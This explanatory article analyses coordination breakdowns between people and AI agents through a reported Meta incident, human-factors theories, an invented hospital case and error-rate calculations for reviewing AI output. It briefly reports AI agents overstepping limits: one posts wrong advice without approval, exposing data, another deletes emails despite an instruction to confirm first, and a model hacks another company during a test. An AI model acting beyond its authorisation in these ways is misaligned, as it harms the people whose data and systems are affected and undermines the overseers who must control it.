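# Coordination breakdowns in systems that combine people and AI

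## What a coordination breakdown is

A coordination breakdown is a failure that happens because people, machines or both are working together from incompatible assumptions about the situation, the plan or who is responsible. Human factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, found such breakdowns among trained operators of automated equipment, and researchers who study cooperative work found them in offices and scientific teams. The problem now extends to AI because companies let AI systems do part of the shared work instead of only answering questions about it.

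An incident at Meta in March 2026 had most of the elements of a coordination breakdown. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to Jyoti Mann's report for The Information, which drew on internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says that only the engineer should have seen the reply. In Privacy Guides' account, *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the advice was wrong and the employee who had asked the question followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale. Its spokesperson,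 Tracy Clayton, said that nobody had mishandled user data.

### The basic terms

The two employees, the agent, the forum and the permissions around the data formed a socio-technical system, in which people, machines, rules and organisations together produce a result that none of them produces alone. The agent changed no settings, and Clayton said it had done nothing beyond posting. On most accounts, the engineer posted nothing. The questioner did make a change, but acted on advice that would not have been there without the agent and the engineer.

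An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, points out that how much an agent does between moments of human involvement depends on both the model and how someone has deployed it. At Meta, the difference between a deployment with a human check and one without was a single step, whether the answer stopped on the engineer's screen or went on to the forum.

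That step was a handoff, the transfer of a task, control or responsibility from one party to another, human or machine. The engineer gave the agent a question to analyse, and the agent sent its answer directly to the questioner, bypassing the engineer, who might have read it first. The information passed on in a handoff matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can act on a wrong reading of the context that another agent held, and traces the risk to handoffs in free text. An agent that sorts insurance claims can pass on a paragraph about a claim or fill in fixed fields for the policy number, date and amount. A missing field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* notes that the post at Meta was labelled as AI-generated, but the press accounts mention no mark showing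 whether a person had checked it.

Escalation means passing a problem to a person or body with more authority or knowledge. A questioner who doubted the advice could have taken it to whoever looked after the system. Meta's security teams later stepped in to contain the exposure.

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that parties share and know that they share. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build it in conversation. One person presents something, the other shows that they have understood, and the pair repair any gap in understanding before going on. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) illustrates this with telephone experiments from the 1960s, in which pairs had to describe unfamiliar patterns to each other and gradually settled on their own names for them. Once both had accepted a name, they no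 longer had to describe the pattern. A reader can act on a forum post without any such exchange.

Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that sharing information is not enough to give people a shared basis for action, because they also need to know what the information currently means for the work. They imagine a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another gathers the data, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. Each can have every file needed for their own part without anyone noticing that a decision behind the files has changed. At Meta, both employees could read the same post, but one may have seen a machine's raw output where the other saw an answer to act on.

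Two more terms come from research on automation. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The questioner knew what the advice was but evidently did not know that following it would open the data. Mode confusion is acting as if a machine were in one operating state when it is in another. An engineer experiences mode confusion when they believe an agent is drafting privately but it is free to publish.

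### Four causes and a test

Failures in a socio-technical system have at least four kinds of cause. A faulty component does its own job badly, such as a program that gives a wrong answer to a clear question. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a system for a purpose that its owner or its rules forbid. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who got into the dashboard of a trading agent and induced it to move about $106,200 in cryptocurrency. Autonomous misbehaviour occurs when an AI system acts outside its instructions or authorisation for reasons that lie in the system itself. A coordination breakdown can happen even when every part works and everyone acts in good faith.

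It is useful to distinguish the causes because they need different repairs. *DeepInsight II* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in robots, gives a very small-scale example. A robot's control modules pass a movement from one to the next, and the movement can fail at the handoff. Sometimes the two modules measure different quantities, so the first can register its part as complete before the robot is ready for the second. This is a coordination breakdown, and an agreed convention between the modules fixes it. In other cases the modules' measures match, but the range of starting positions that the next movement needs is narrower than the smallest step the robot can take. This is not a coordination breakdown, and no convention would fix it, so engineers have to change what the robot can do.

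A working test for a coordination breakdown is whether the harm would still have occurred if every party had correctly known the others' state, plan and authority. If it would not have, a coordination breakdown was among its causes. A party's state is what it is doing and what it has or has not checked. Its plan is what it will do next, and its authority is what it may do and whose approval it needs.

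Without limits, the test would classify nearly every failure as a coordination breakdown. Knowing about the other parties therefore cannot include knowing the right answer to the task. The exposure would not have happened if the questioner had known the advice was wrong, but the same is true of all bad advice, and counting such cases would make every faulty component a coordination breakdown. The test could also include all autonomous misbehaviour, because anyone who knew that an agent was about to break its instructions could often stop it. A second question prevents this: would the harm have occurred if the AI system had kept to its instructions and authorisation? If better knowledge would only have helped someone catch a system that was breaking its instructions or exceeding its authorisation, the case belongs under autonomous misbehaviour. If people were also mistaken about what the system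 could reach, or who was watching it, the case belongs under both categories.

Authority is the hardest of the three conditions to define. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) distinguishes three levels. Users say what they want at the level of the task, software grants permission for single operations, and harm builds up at the level of the outcome. In Huang's example, a log could show forty-seven approvals but not what they were leading to. Two parties can therefore agree on every permission and still disagree on what the user authorised.

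### The test applied to Meta

By most accounts, the engineer did not expect the agent to post. Had the engineer known it would, they could have read the answer first or kept it off the forum. According to Clayton, the questioner knew that a bot had written the answer, because the footer carried a disclaimer and the questioner's own reply on the thread showed that they knew. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the questioner also knew that no colleague had approved the answer. An answer that appears because a colleague asked for it can easily look like one that the colleague has approved.

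The incident was probably a coordination breakdown by this test. But if the questioner knew everything relevant about the source and acted anyway, better knowledge of the other parties would not have changed what the questioner did. The Verge also reports that it is unclear whether the engineer had meant to post the answer anyway. If the engineer would have posted it without reading it, the same harm would have followed with everyone's consent.

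The companion question is just as awkward. The unapproved post was a link in the chain, but "without approval" covers two different things. In the wording of Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the engineer had not directed the agent to post, which is weaker than having forbidden it. If the tool's settings allowed posting and the engineer did not know, this was mode confusion. If the agent had an instruction to ask first and ignored it, this was autonomous misbehaviour. (A month earlier Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told an agent built on the open-source platform OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it deleted her emails regardless. That case is much easier to classify.)

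The wrong advice was a component fault, and a correct answer posted in the same unapproved way would presumably have done no damage. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report listed other issues behind the breach, but the press did not learn what they were. The questioner may have been careless, but nothing in the coverage points to misuse, which means deliberately pursuing a forbidden end.

One incident therefore had at least two of the four causes, and quite possibly three. Since removing any one of them might have prevented the harm, it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed. Wang and colleagues dealt with a related problem by letting coders assign every failure mode that an incident's reports supported. A tally that allows only one cause per incident loses some of this information, and the result depends on which cause the person filling in the form notices first.

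Even the sequence of events is not quite certain. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes one engineer who consulted the agent on the forum and followed its instructions. This version has no second employee and no unapproved post. That small change removes most of the coordination from the story, leaving a person who trusted a faulty tool. The other accounts are more reliable, because they agree on two employees and The Information worked from internal documents.

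### Why people dispute the labels

Most headlines focused on what the agent did. The Information and The Verge both called it "rogue", while ITPro's headline, *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, focused on the engineer. Clayton did too, telling The Verge that the exposure would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". Calling the incident "user error" blames an employee and calling it "rogue AI" blames the machine, but both move blame away from the people who chose to give an agent access to the forum.

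A company has a stake in how it classifies its own incidents. Futurism accused Meta of shifting the blame to human error, then speculated that Meta might want to play the incident down to avoid embarrassment or play it up to support a reputation for powerful AI. Because a company may have such motives, its own classification cannot settle the cause, whether it blames people or the AI.

Labels also become fixed once they enter a database. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, opens with "a rogue AI agent" and attributes the harm to the system's "use and malfunction". An AI system wrote the entry from press coverage, and the monitor marks it as AI-written. In the AI Incident Database, an editor working from The Verge's article wrote in *Incident 1471* that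 the agent "purportedly" resembled OpenClaw and that an employee "reportedly" followed its advice. A researcher counting "rogue" entries would include the incident if they used the OECD's wording, but not if they used the AI Incident Database's.

The same split appeared in August 2026, when Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Meta described a "misconfiguration" in testing by an outside firm, while the headline on the Associated Press report *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) referred to bots going rogue. The two descriptions are compatible, because a set-up mistake gave the model internet access and the model then exploited a security hole in someone else's service.

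### Two claims and what would test them

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a synthesis of research from medicine, journalism, defence and other fields, concludes that many failures of collaboration stem from connected social and technical dynamics and not from isolated technical deficiencies. This is much weaker than the claim that coordination breakdowns cause more failures than autonomous misbehaviour, which has obvious appeal after a case like Meta's. Coordination breakdowns could cause many failures without causing more than autonomous misbehaviour does, and a technical deficiency is not the same thing as an AI system exceeding its authority.

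A sample of incidents not chosen for their news value would be good evidence for the claim if harm depended on false beliefs about the other parties more often than on a system exceeding its authorisation. The claim would also gain support if better handoffs or clearer authority reduced failures without any change to the AI system. Evidence against it would include incidents in which the people involved understood the situation and the system broke its instructions anyway, and remedies that improved everyone's understanding without reducing the harm. Cases with both causes have to count on both sides. The claim is also about the number of failures, not their severity, and a thousand muddled handoffs could matter less than one serious act of misbehaviour.

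Defining coordination breakdowns too broadly makes them seem more common than they are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a finding that roughly one in three failures in multi-agent systems was miscoordination between agents. The forms listed include withholding information, which clearly belongs in the category, but also a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can occur in an agent working alone.

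The other claim is that the resulting incidents can change how a technology develops. INCIBE reports that Meta strengthened its controls on agents in sensitive processes after March 2026, but it lists only possible measures. Even a confirmed change in settings would be weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a lasting change in design, regulation or what customers will buy, with some reason to think it would not have happened without the incident. The strongest cases would show path dependence, in which early events limit how a technology can easily develop later. Changes that were already under way, or that companies quietly reversed once attention faded, would count against the claim.

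The evidence on what causes coordination breakdowns comes from theory and calculation, laboratory experiments, accident investigations, companies' incident reports, field studies and trials of remedies. The evidence on how incidents affect a technology's course comes from the history of older technologies and from what companies, regulators and customers have done since the AI incidents began.

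## Theories of why people and machines lose coordination

Most theories of coordination breakdowns are older than AI agents and come from studies of chemical plants, cockpits, telephone calls and nuclear power stations. Some place the fault in the job that automation leaves for people, and others in how the parties communicate, in the machine's changing settings or in the design of the whole system.

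An invented case makes the theories easier to compare. In a hospital, a nurse supervises an AI agent that allocates beds to new patients. One evening he wants bed 12 to stay empty because the patient in bed 11 has a weakened immune system. He types "hold 12 for now", and the agent replies that it has understood and is holding the bed. The nurse doesn't know that holds expire after six hours. The agent normally proposes a bed and waits for approval, but it assigns beds directly when the queue in the emergency department passes a certain length. At two in the morning, after the hold has expired, the queue passes that length and the agent gives bed 12 to a patient with influenza. The nurse sees the entry, takes it for another proposal and goes back to a patient who needs him. Porters bring the new patient up. No equipment has failed, and the agent has stayed within its settings.

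### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but don't know how to automate every task. The operators keep the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automating the other tasks makes both of these jobs harder.

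Operators have trouble taking over from automation because their manual skills fade when they don't use them. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, so they struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

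An operator who has to step in at once also lacks context. People who control a process by hand keep track of what it is doing and what they will need to do next. Bainbridge noted that such operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up this knowledge.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, people can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results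 look acceptable.

On this account, the trouble with bed 12 started months earlier, when the nurse stopped allocating beds himself. At two in the morning he has no up-to-date picture of which beds are free and why, and after hundreds of sensible entries he has little reason to read the next one closely. To counter fading skill, Bainbridge proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. She wrote that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them.

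Bainbridge acknowledged that automation can improve performance. In experiments she cited, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her argument to the researchers who adopted it. She used "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger, and they apply the term to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

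### Keeping common ground

Bainbridge remarked in passing that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Research on conversation explains how people come to share such knowledge.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that saying something is only half of a contribution to a conversation. The listener may not notice it, may not hear it properly, or may hear the words without understanding them. The contribution is complete once both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. They look for positive evidence of this, such as a nod, a reply that fits or continued attention, rather than assuming it when nobody objects. They look for more evidence when precision matters. In one set of calls to British directory enquiries,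 customers repeated the telephone number back over 70% of the time.

Checking that they understand each other takes people effort, and they try to keep their joint effort low. How much effort a check takes depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost none in a face-to-face conversation, but in typed chat it is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. Clark and Brennan therefore predicted that people would use whichever techniques took the pair the least effort in the medium they had.

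AI systems that write fluently complicate this. When a person gives a fitting reply, it is good evidence that they understood, because such a reply is hard to produce otherwise. A language model can produce one whether or not the system will go on to act as the user expects. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) argue that collaboration breaks down when an exchange looks more like a partnership than is justified by its capacity for building shared understanding. The user then has to work out what went wrong, supply the missing assumptions and steer the system back. Lindley and colleagues similarly argue that being able to talk to a system in ordinary language does not by itself provide the means to establish and repair understanding. The argument is plausible, but Vishwarupe and colleagues based theirs on interviews with 16 designers, developers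 and other practitioners. Such interviews can show how people describe the trouble, but not how often fluent replies cause it.

The nurse's exchange with the agent fits the pattern. He meant "for now" to last until he said otherwise, but the agent recorded six hours. Its reply, "Understood", looked like the acceptance that completes a contribution, so he had no reason to check what it had recorded.

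The psychologist Gary Klein, the engineer David Woods and others extended this work from conversation to shared tasks in general. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue that the parties to a shared task must be able to predict one another's actions, redirect one another when conditions change, and maintain their common ground. These requirements rest on the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating and to tell the others before dropping out.

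They also describe a breakdown that recurred in the cases they studied. One person believes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation and then misreads what the colleague says and does, until something happens that doesn't fit the belief.

One example comes from a flight simulation in which researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would lighten the wing and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish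 that they were losing fuel.

Klein and colleagues doubted that having people report back what they understood would prevent many such failures, because people tend to do it only when they are already unsure. They expected explaining the purpose of a request to work better. If the nurse had written that nobody with an infection should go next to bed 11, the agent could still have applied that rule after the hold expired.

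The requirements are harder for machines to meet. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced them to two: users must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, added that adapting to a user may make an agent less predictable. They wrote that no automation that existed or was on the horizon at the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact as people do.

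The Basic Compact also affects how researchers count failures. Klein and colleagues treat a party that abandons the work without telling anyone as a case of lost common ground, since the others still believe that the agreement holds. An AI agent that silently disregarded its instructions would fit that description, but this is autonomous misbehaviour rather than a coordination breakdown. Researchers who used the theory's categories to count coordination breakdowns would therefore count too many.

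### The wrong mode and the wrong world

Mode confusion is a narrower problem. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on its mode.

*How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) traced the problem to flexibility. Designers add modes so that a machine can do a job in different ways under different conditions. The user then has to know how each mode works, choose between them and keep track of which one is active. Autonomy makes the tracking harder because the machine can change mode without a new command. For example, an autopilot climbing to a set altitude switches to holding that altitude when it gets there. If the display barely marks the change, the pilot keeps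 taking actions that were right for the previous mode. In an earlier report, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), Woods observed that clumsy technology tends to place new demands on users at the busiest or most critical moments. The bed agent switches to direct assignment when the emergency department is full, which is when the nurse is least likely to look for the change.

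A machine's model of the world can also be wrong. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. In Woods's paraphrase, such a machine cannot determine whether its model matches reality, so it does what is right for the model and may do harm in the world. Woods adds that the harm grows as people give more authority to more capable systems. He draws on a re-analysis of eighteen aviation events to explain how such mismatches develop.

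The bed agent's choice would have been a good one if bed 12 had been an ordinary empty bed. A clearer display would have cleared up the nurse's mode confusion, but it would not have given the agent information about the patient in bed 11. Someone outside the agent has to notice that kind of error, and that job falls to the tired monitor Bainbridge describes. Woods calls such behaviour "misbehaviour", but it need not be autonomous misbehaviour in the sense of exceeding authority, because a machine that applies its instructions literally can do harm while following all of them.

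### Accidents of the whole system

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some accidents no one party is at fault. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he classified systems by the complexity of their interactions and how tightly they are coupled. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another with little slack, leaving no time to stop and few possible substitutions. Complexity lets small failures combine unexpectedly, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, not because he thought they were frequent. He attributed most accidents to ordinary component failures.

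Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to run such systems. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and well-drilled procedures, and he thought an organisation could not fully have both. In his view, extra safety devices would not solve the problem, because they add more interactions. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

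In the hospital, the expiring hold, the long queue and the switch to direct assignment were each harmless alone. The hospital had no reason to test them together because nobody had thought of them as connected. Together they caused a breakdown because the system was tightly coupled. If there had been ten spare beds, the agent would probably have chosen a different bed.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no component fails. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a loop in which a controller, either a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a model of the process's current state and how that state changes. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model stops matching the process, and a command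 that would be safe according to the model can be dangerous. The controller may give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both worked as specified.

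Leveson places these loops in a hierarchy, with managers controlling operators and regulators controlling companies. When two controllers share a process, each may leave an action to the other or undo what the other has done. The nurse and the agent both controlled bed 12, and both had a defective model. The agent's model lacked the reason for the hold, and the nurse's lacked the expiry time and the change of mode. Leveson would also ask why the hospital's managers had chosen those settings without arranging for anyone to be notified when a hold lapsed. She would look for dangerous interactions at the design stage and build in constraints against them, whereas Perrow would loosen the system or abandon it.

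A hospital that followed all of these theorists' advice would run into contradictions. A warning at each change of mode would help the nurse keep track, but Bainbridge pointed out that many flashing red lights confuse people, and in Perrow's theory the warning would be one more part that could interact with the others. An hour of manual allocation in each shift would preserve the nurse's skill but create another handoff. Spare beds would be consistent with all the theories, but they are expensive.

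### Organisations that rarely fail

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. These ran complex, hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this record to constant training, people checking one another's work, and authority that shifted with the pace of events. People followed rank in quiet periods and deferred to whoever knew most about the problem in busy ones. If so, an organisation can be centralised at some times and decentralised at others. In 1999, Karl Weick and colleagues described the underlying habit as continual mindfulness, which Klein and colleagues interpret as a search for early signs of trouble, including lost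 common ground.

Perrow's defenders answered that a good safety record can depend heavily on luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a series of alarming near misses in its files. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and colleagues objected that reliability and safety differ, because parts that reliably meet their specifications can still be dangerous together.

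The Berkeley studies weaken Perrow's case that serious accidents are unavoidable in certain systems. They are consistent with Bainbridge and Klein, who would both expect extensive practice and communication to help. It is less clear that a hospital or a software company could copy what aircraft carriers do. Carrier crews drill constantly on equipment that changes slowly, while a supplier could use a software update to change the behaviour of an AI agent that manages hospital beds.

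### Explanations that fit everything

Another objection is that the theories can explain any accident once it has happened. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami. A dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route, which the captain and air traffic control accepted. The next control centre rejected it and put the plane back on its original route. The captain agreed, assuming the centre knew about the weather. The plane had to circle behind the storms until its fuel ran low, and then the crew flew through them.

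Klein and colleagues explain this case as a loss of common ground. Leveson could say that a controller had an incomplete model of the weather. Perrow could describe an unplanned interaction between a storm and a boundary between control centres, in a system that low fuel had made tightly coupled. The facts don't favour any of the three explanations. Critics object that Perrow had no agreed measure of complexity or coupling and placed industries on his chart by judgement, an objection the sociologist Andrew Hopkins set out in 1999. An analyst who already knows about an accident can therefore easily find that the system was complex.

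Common ground has drawn similar complaints. *Reconsidering Common Ground* describes difficulties in applying Clark's theory of conversation to a recording of abdominal surgery. Timothy Koschmann later argued that the theory does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person from one turn to the next, and questioned its use in studying awareness at work. Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) objected that in realistic settings people share activities, not just concepts. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* replies that most criticisms concern the part of the theory about spoken conversation, and that Clark's broader model of joint action still helps researchers analyse and design shared work. This reply defends the theory's usefulness but does not make the theory easier to refute.

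Common ground theory has limits. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) identifies cases in AI-assisted software development where someone has received a contribution but cannot act on it at that point. The paper distinguishes these cases from failures of common ground, which further interaction might repair.

The vagueness of these theories is no reason to go back to blaming operators, because that explanation is just as easy to fit after a failure. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people in many industries attribute failures to erratic individuals close to the event and claim that the system otherwise worked as designed.

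One prediction about common ground has already turned out to be wrong. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* predicted that people and AI systems would ask for more clarification and make more repairs when they could not see the same view of a task, but both made less effort. Clark and Brennan's theory could explain this result, since checking takes more work without a shared view and people avoid checks that take a lot of work. But the theory could also explain more checking, so it has not predicted either outcome, and a proper test would require estimating how much work checking takes before measuring how much of it people do.

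Bainbridge's account is easier to test. If it is right, people who have only been monitoring should take over less well than people who have been in control, and the gap should widen as the automation becomes more reliable and leaves them less practice. If both groups took over equally well, that would be evidence against her explanation. If Sarter and Woods are right, mode errors should cluster where machines change mode without a command, and should become less common when a display makes the change obvious.

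The researchers on common ground also disagree about a remedy. Some practitioners whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed ask an AI system to restate its assumptions, which is close to the reporting back that Klein and colleagues doubted would help much. A trial could settle the disagreement by having teams use restatement, an explanation of purpose, or neither, and comparing how many misunderstandings reach the patient.

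Leveson's framework is closer to a method than a hypothesis, so a practical test would check whether analysts who use it find dangerous interactions that analysts using older methods miss in the same design. To test Perrow's theory, people would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling before they know the accident records. The theory would be wrong if the complex, tightly coupled systems had no worse accident records than equally hazardous systems with more slack.

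## Calculations: how reliable parts make an unreliable whole

Perrow and Leveson both argued that a system can fail even when its parts work. Simple arithmetic can show how large that effect might be. The worked examples here use invented numbers, so they show that a failure is possible and what it depends on, but not how often it happens. Finding that out requires measuring the rates in a real workplace.

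### Checking the AI's work

Suppose an AI system codes 1,000 insurance claims and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate (e) of 5%. A human reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones (d) but also changes 4% of the correct ones to something wrong (f). The reviewer fixes 30 claims and spoils 38, leaving 58 wrong. As a formula, the joint error rate is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f = 2% + 3.8% = 5.8%

The review made the output worse, even though the reviewer caught most of the errors and left 96% of the correct claims alone.

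Review helps only if it fixes more claims than it spoils, which requires d/f to exceed (1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 5%, the ratio has to exceed 19, and this reviewer's is 15. If the supplier cuts the AI's error rate to 1%, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a more accurate AI needs a more accurate reviewer. A reviewer who still corrected 60% of the errors would have to spoil less than about 0.6% of the correct claims.

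*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits accuracy in the same way for language models that revise their own answers, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds. If d and f stay constant, each round moves the error rate closer to f/(f + d), whatever the starting rate. For the claims reviewer, f/(f + d) is 6.25%. Review would therefore lower the error rate of an AI that was wrong 10% of the time but raise it for one that was wrong 5% of the time. A second reviewer of the same kind would raise the latter's error rate slightly further.

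Language models that revise their own answers have sometimes lowered their accuracy and sometimes raised it. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers to a set of yes/no questions but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B made 19.1% of its correct answers to school maths problems wrong, yet its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because most of its first answers had been wrong.

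The result depends on f, the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that f is zero, so review can't do harm in its model. That assumption is reasonable where reviewers can test a correction before making it, but less so where they rely on judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct ratings. If the experts had acted on every disagreement and always replaced an error with the right rating, their review would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. But they often recognised a problem without changing their own rating.

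A system's reliability also depends on what happens to rejected answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), an AI system reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. This did little damage because the system returned the same correct answer after 83% of those rejections.

The formula also treats d and f as fixed while the AI improves, which is doubtful. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so d may fall as errors become rarer. A reviewer who expects few errors may also change fewer correct outputs. If so, f would fall too, and the ratio could move either way.

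Incentives more clearly lower d. Yin and colleagues prove that if an employer pays reviewers only for accuracy, the pay needed to keep them trying grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, because a reviewer who accepts everything is then almost always right. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) behaved similarly when researchers told it how often the drafts were wrong. It nearly always checked either every line or none, and switched close to the error rate at which full checking became worthwhile.

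The formula has no term for corrections that cause a different problem. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports that structured corrections to a clinical AI resolved 74% of first errors in a hospital's cases, compared with 26% for bare rejections, which told the AI only that it was wrong. But new potential harm followed 28% of the structured corrections and 19% of the bare rejections.

If the reviewer spoils a claim by misjudging it, that is a component fault. It would be a coordination breakdown if the reviewer changed the claim because they wrongly believed the AI had skipped a check.

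### Shared blind spots

A second opinion is most useful when the two parties make different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analysed a team in which a person and an AI system each give an answer and a confidence rating, and a rule combines them. The team can beat both members only if their errors don't coincide too often and their ratings show who is more likely to be right when they disagree. Guo and colleagues call this second requirement metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong.

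If the person's error rate is h, the AI's is m and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the chance that both are wrong is:

hm + ρ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

Suppose that each is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and that when they disagree, the more confident one is right 70% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 86.4% |
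| 0.4 | 10.4% | 19.2% | 83.8% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 81.3% |

The team can gain only on questions where its members disagree, and they disagree less often when their errors are correlated. The gain depends just as much on the ratings. If the ratings carried no information, the team would pick the right answer in half the disagreements, and its accuracy would be 80% in every row.

Guo and colleagues conclude that no rule of this kind can beat the better member when the correlation is above a threshold, ρ*. For two equally accurate members who do little better than guessing, ρ* is roughly their accuracy, or about 0.5. The paper's plain-English explanation also uses this shortcut for members who are right 80% of the time, which gives a threshold of 0.8. But the paper's formula gives 3.2 for that case, and a correlation can't be higher than 1. A footnote limits the formula to accuracies near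 chance, so the shortcut is unreliable for a competent team.

Confidence ratings help a team only if using them to settle disagreements works better than always siding with the person. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%. If their errors are uncorrelated, the person is right in 79% of disagreements, so the ratings have to pick the right answer more often than that. At a correlation of 0.4, the figure to beat rises to 93%. The threshold is the correlation at which even the best use of the ratings only matches always siding with the person.

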